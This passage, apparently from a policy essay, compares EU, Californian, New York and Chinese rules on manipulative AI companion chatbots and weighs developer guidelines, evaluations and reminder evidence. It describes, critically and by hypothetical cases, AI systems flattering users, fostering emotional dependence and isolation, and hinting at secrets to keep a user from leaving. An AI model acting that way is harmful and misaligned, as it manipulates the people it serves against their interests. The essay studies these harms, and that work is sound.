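Both provisions cover systems that distort someone's behaviour, whether that is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't defend itself by saying it meant no harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 extend the first ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Commission has therefore sided with the philosophers who think a system can manipulate people without having intentions.

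Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app came under data protection law. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined the company behind Replika 5 million euros, partly because it hadn't checked users' ages properly.

### California and New York

A legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), says the bill attempts to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". But the enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), doesn't forbid manipulation. It requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

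In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, a stricter law for minors that replaces the earlier duties towards users known to be minors (California Legislature, 2026). From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot, and independent auditors will check their compliance. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

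One of New York's two laws, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has protected users of all ages since November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), companies must tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't communicating with a human, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Article 47 doesn't cover systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. California exempts only bots that people use solely for such purposes, so a general assistant that someone treats as a friend is more likely to fall under California's law.

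Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to minors and goes much further. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer minors. A chatbot may not claim to experience human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or encourage the user to isolate themselves. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the definition is broad enough to include chatbots not sold as companions.

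In October 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm to children. The commission was seeking information and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

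### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's Interim Measures, in effect since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (City-Yuwa, シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026) translates the full text into Japanese. Article 8 forbids companies from indulging users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, a service's goals may not include replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or making them dependent.

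The rules also require companies to remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as a duty only towards users who show signs of dependence, but the translated text applies it to everyone and adds a separate warning for dependent users. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

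The Measures also require companies to announce in advance, if they can, that they are closing a service. This would matter a great deal to the old man in THE WIDOWER. Cheong reports that many users were upset when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

The Measures encourage companionship for the elderly, so the government evidently doesn't regard every emotional attachment to an AI as harmful. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Measures with the Californian and New York laws of 2025. Xin argues that American law leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the effects on their social lives. That was a fair description of the 2025 laws, but it doesn't fit New York's Article 48, which regulates ordinary flattery.

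### The rules compared

| Rule | Conduct covered | Is intent needed? | Harm threshold | Who is protected | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions | No intent to harm; the effect on behaviour is enough | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Everyone | Not to sell or use such a system | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
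| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | No; the effect on behaviour is enough | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | People with those vulnerabilities | Not to sell or use such a system | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | No | None for the duties; injury for a lawsuit | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Disclosure if users might be misled; a suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
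| New York, Article 47 | Offering an AI companion | No | None | All users | A notice at the start and every three hours; a suicide protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Twelve features, including emotional appeals, flattery and encouraging isolation | No | None | Under-18s | To check ages and keep these features from minors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| China, Interim Measures | Fostering dependence that damages relationships; psychological manipulation; obstructing exit | Not mentioned, though Article 10 bans certain goals | Damage to relationships or interests; none for obstructing exit | All users, with extra duties to minors and the elderly | Two-hourly reminders; easy exit; no virtual partners for minors | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); authorities can also stop the service |

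A large company could easily afford China's highest fine, so the power to shut down its service is a much stronger threat. Only the Attorney General can enforce New York's Article 47, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but in California an injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act.

### A single farewell

If the company in THE FAREWELL trained its app to hint at a confession when the woman says good night, the reply is plausibly a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, and it may lead her to stay instead of going to bed. But the ban requires significant harm, and losing ten minutes of sleep doesn't qualify. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the lost sleep of a million users, though each of them would have lost very little.

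The reply is legal in California, and in New York if she is an adult. If she were 16, Article 48 would probably forbid it, because the app simulates feelings to appeal to hers. The company could owe up to $25,000, even if she went straight to sleep.

China's rule on leaving fits the case best, because it forbids prolonging a conversation to stop someone from going and doesn't require proof of harm. It applies when a user asks to exit, for example by closing a window or typing a keyword. It is debatable whether "good night" counts as such a request. If it doesn't, a company could respect the exit button and still respond to farewells by hinting at secrets. Regulators could settle this by stating that ordinary goodbyes count.

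In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a Legal Affairs Reference interview, Xin says that the principles behind the Measures need to become instructions that engineers can follow and auditors can check. The rule on leaving is already close to that standard.

### Three years of evenings

Time-based reminders may never reach the woman in THE SLOW DRIFT. Suppose she talks to an AI for an hour and fifty minutes every evening. Over three years that comes to

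110 minutes × 1,095 days ≈ 2,000 hours,

without a single two-hour session. In China she would never see the reminder about time, and in New York she would get the daily notice that she isn't talking to a human, which she already knows.

The EU's law takes account of harms that accumulate over time, which its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) refer to. A regulator would still need to find a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability, show that it distorted her behaviour, and show that losing touch with her friends is significant harm. If every conversation was honest and pleasant, the case would fail on the first requirement.

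China's Article 8 comes closer because it mentions damage to real relationships. But it applies only if the app indulged her excessively, and she may have drifted from her friends for another reason, such as their move to another city. Article 18 also requires companies to warn users who seem too dependent, but leaves companies to decide how much dependence is too much. The Measures require large services to submit safety assessments that include how long people use the service. This could help regulators notice a drift across many users even if they can't prove it for any one user.

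New York's Article 48 bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for an app to exploit a teenager's troubles, but it also keeps the app from detecting that he has stopped mentioning his friends. The app also may not ask unprompted questions about his feelings. A legislator could reasonably accept this tradeoff, since companies have more to gain from exploiting such memories than from sending customers back to their friends.

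### Why legislators set harm thresholds

Rules that require significant harm will miss some real wrongs, but legislators have good reasons for them. One is the need for proof, since a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover could be billions of euros. A court shouldn't impose that just because an official thinks a user should see her friends more often. A suicide or an emptied bank account is easier to establish, though the court still has to decide whether the AI caused it.

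Another reason for a threshold is to leave room for ordinary persuasion. Without one, a chatbot that encouraged a nervous student might break the law. The AI Act's recitals exempt lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, and don't treat common and legitimate advertising as harmful manipulation in itself. The Commission's guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

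New York's Article 48 bans flattery and sycophancy but doesn't define them, as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes. It also bans emotional appeals even when the user asks for them, so a 17-year-old smoker could not get the help that worked in THE COACH. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague and overbroad. Tech:NYC, an industry group, objects that protecting children shouldn't cut them off from useful tools, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). These groups have a commercial interest in a weaker law, but a developer would still struggle to say when "Well done, that's a good essay" becomes flattery.

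China's broader terms attract similar criticism. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Measures define key concepts poorly and identify vulnerable users too crudely. They propose considering users' mental state as well as their age. Mental state would be a better guide to the risk of dependence, since a depressed 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a cheerful 80-year-old. But companies would have to collect more intimate information about their users to assess it.

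Legislators can forbid a specific feature without requiring proof of serious harm or banning vaguely described behaviour. China, for example, forbids obstructing users who try to leave. Such a ban is workable because the feature has little legitimate use and an inspector can test for it. Air-quality law is a better model for slow changes. The EU limits both the hourly and the yearly average concentration of nitrogen dioxide, because air that never breaches the hourly limit can still be unhealthy to breathe for years. Companies could similarly report how their users' habits change over a year, and nobody would have to prove that a particular user suffered.

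### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that cover much of what the laws leave out. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

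The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it but should also help them find support elsewhere. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion.

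OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users towards an agenda of the model's own, including through psychological manipulation, or pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. It also tells them not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which tells models to support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone treats the model as a companion.

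Both sets of rules count against the reply in THE FAREWELL. An app that had to explain "I said that because people stay when I hint at a secret" would clearly fail Anthropic's test. Both also cover the danger in THE SLOW DRIFT, which most of the laws don't. But a model can follow the rules only if it can tell what is happening, and a model that remembers nothing from last month can't tell that the woman used to mention her Thursday dinners. Even with a memory, it would have to judge whether she is lonely or just busy, and it might annoy her by asking.

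Each company also wrote its own rules and can change them when it likes. It faces no fixed penalty for breaking them, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its product. The rules don't cover companion apps that run on other companies' models. And a written instruction doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour it describes.

Outside researchers have found that AI models don't always follow their developers' published guidelines. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. AI models, including the developers' own, judged the answers, so the test shows at least that some models fail by a standard that their developers' own models apply. In *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite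 tested behaviour closer to the cases discussed here. They gave four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, 368 prompts based on what people write about their AI companions. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

Both tests came before Anthropic's 2026 constitution and OpenAI's section on real-world ties, so they don't show whether current models comply. They also used short exchanges, but to test the rules on reliance, researchers would need to simulate months of conversations with someone who gradually stops mentioning other people.

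### Do reminders and time limits work?

New York Assembly member Alex Bores has made the case for reminding users that a chatbot is an AI. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he thinks people know this but gradually start treating the chatbot as human, and that an interruption can stop their attachment from growing. This is a better argument than saying that users don't know. But most of Muldoon's interviewees grew attached despite knowing, and *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that transparency alone isn't enough.

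Reminders might even do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such messages could distress isolated people by reminding them that no human is listening. The paper does not test this experimentally, but its argument is a reason to test when reminders should appear. A notice that interrupts a man describing his wife's death is worse than one that appears when he opens the app.

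Evidence from other products suggests that users mostly ignore reminders. TikTok's default prompt for teenagers, which appears after an hour of use, reduced their average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents NPR reported on in 2024. Chatbot users might respond differently, but California's three-hour reminder seems unlikely to do much better than a prompt after one hour.

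Mandatory limits are stricter but can also fail. In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined afterwards. Their data didn't show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a decline among minors. Still, a teenager might borrow a parent's account to get around the limit, and California's new time limits could run into the same problem.

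Limits that people choose for themselves look more promising. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and let some of them set daily limits on their own apps. Those users spent 16% less time on the studied apps, even though the limits were optional. This suggests that many people want to use their phones less and will accept help. Self-imposed limits also avoid most objections about paternalism, since the user decides how much is too much. A limit wouldn't help the woman in THE SLOW DRIFT once she had stopped wanting to see her friends, but it could help if she set it in the first year.

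### Other ways to build these systems

A system can encourage human contact without limiting conversation. Users would soon ignore a standard line at the end of every reply, such as "Consider talking to a friend". A more useful suggestion would mention a particular person, such as "You said your sister has been through this too. Have you told her?" That requires memory and some tact, because the sister may be part of the problem. Developers would also have to check whether people who received such suggestions saw more of others or just learned to stop mentioning their families.

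What a company measures may matter more than any single feature. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but these reports won't show whether anyone got help. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about how much time people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. That is a sensible measure for someone who wants a recipe, but it doesn't suit the widower, who comes for companionship and has no task to finish.

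A better test would use the randomised comparisons that companies already run on new features. Companies could follow both groups of users for six months and ask how lonely they are, how often they see friends and whether they have tried to cut down. If the version that keeps people on longer also leaves them lonelier, the company should drop it. Asking about time with friends as well as satisfaction would help to identify users who have grown content with less company. A regulator could require large companies to run these comparisons and publish the results, which would be fairer than judging a company by a few alarming transcripts.

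*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises a more basic alternative in its title. Many tasks don't need a conversational partner. The man in THE LONG EVENING wanted a recipe, and a program could have given him a page with ingredients, a timer and a button to change the number of servings. It wouldn't have asked how his day had been, and he would probably have eaten an hour earlier. The woman in THE DRAFTED MESSAGES could use a tool that marks an unclear sentence in her own apology and leaves the rewriting to her.

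Such tools would reduce the influence that people never asked for, and companies wouldn't have to decide how much affection to show when giving someone a recipe. They would also be worse at some tasks, since a confused cook may need to ask three questions before he knows what he wants. And they offer little to the widower, who wants the conversation itself.
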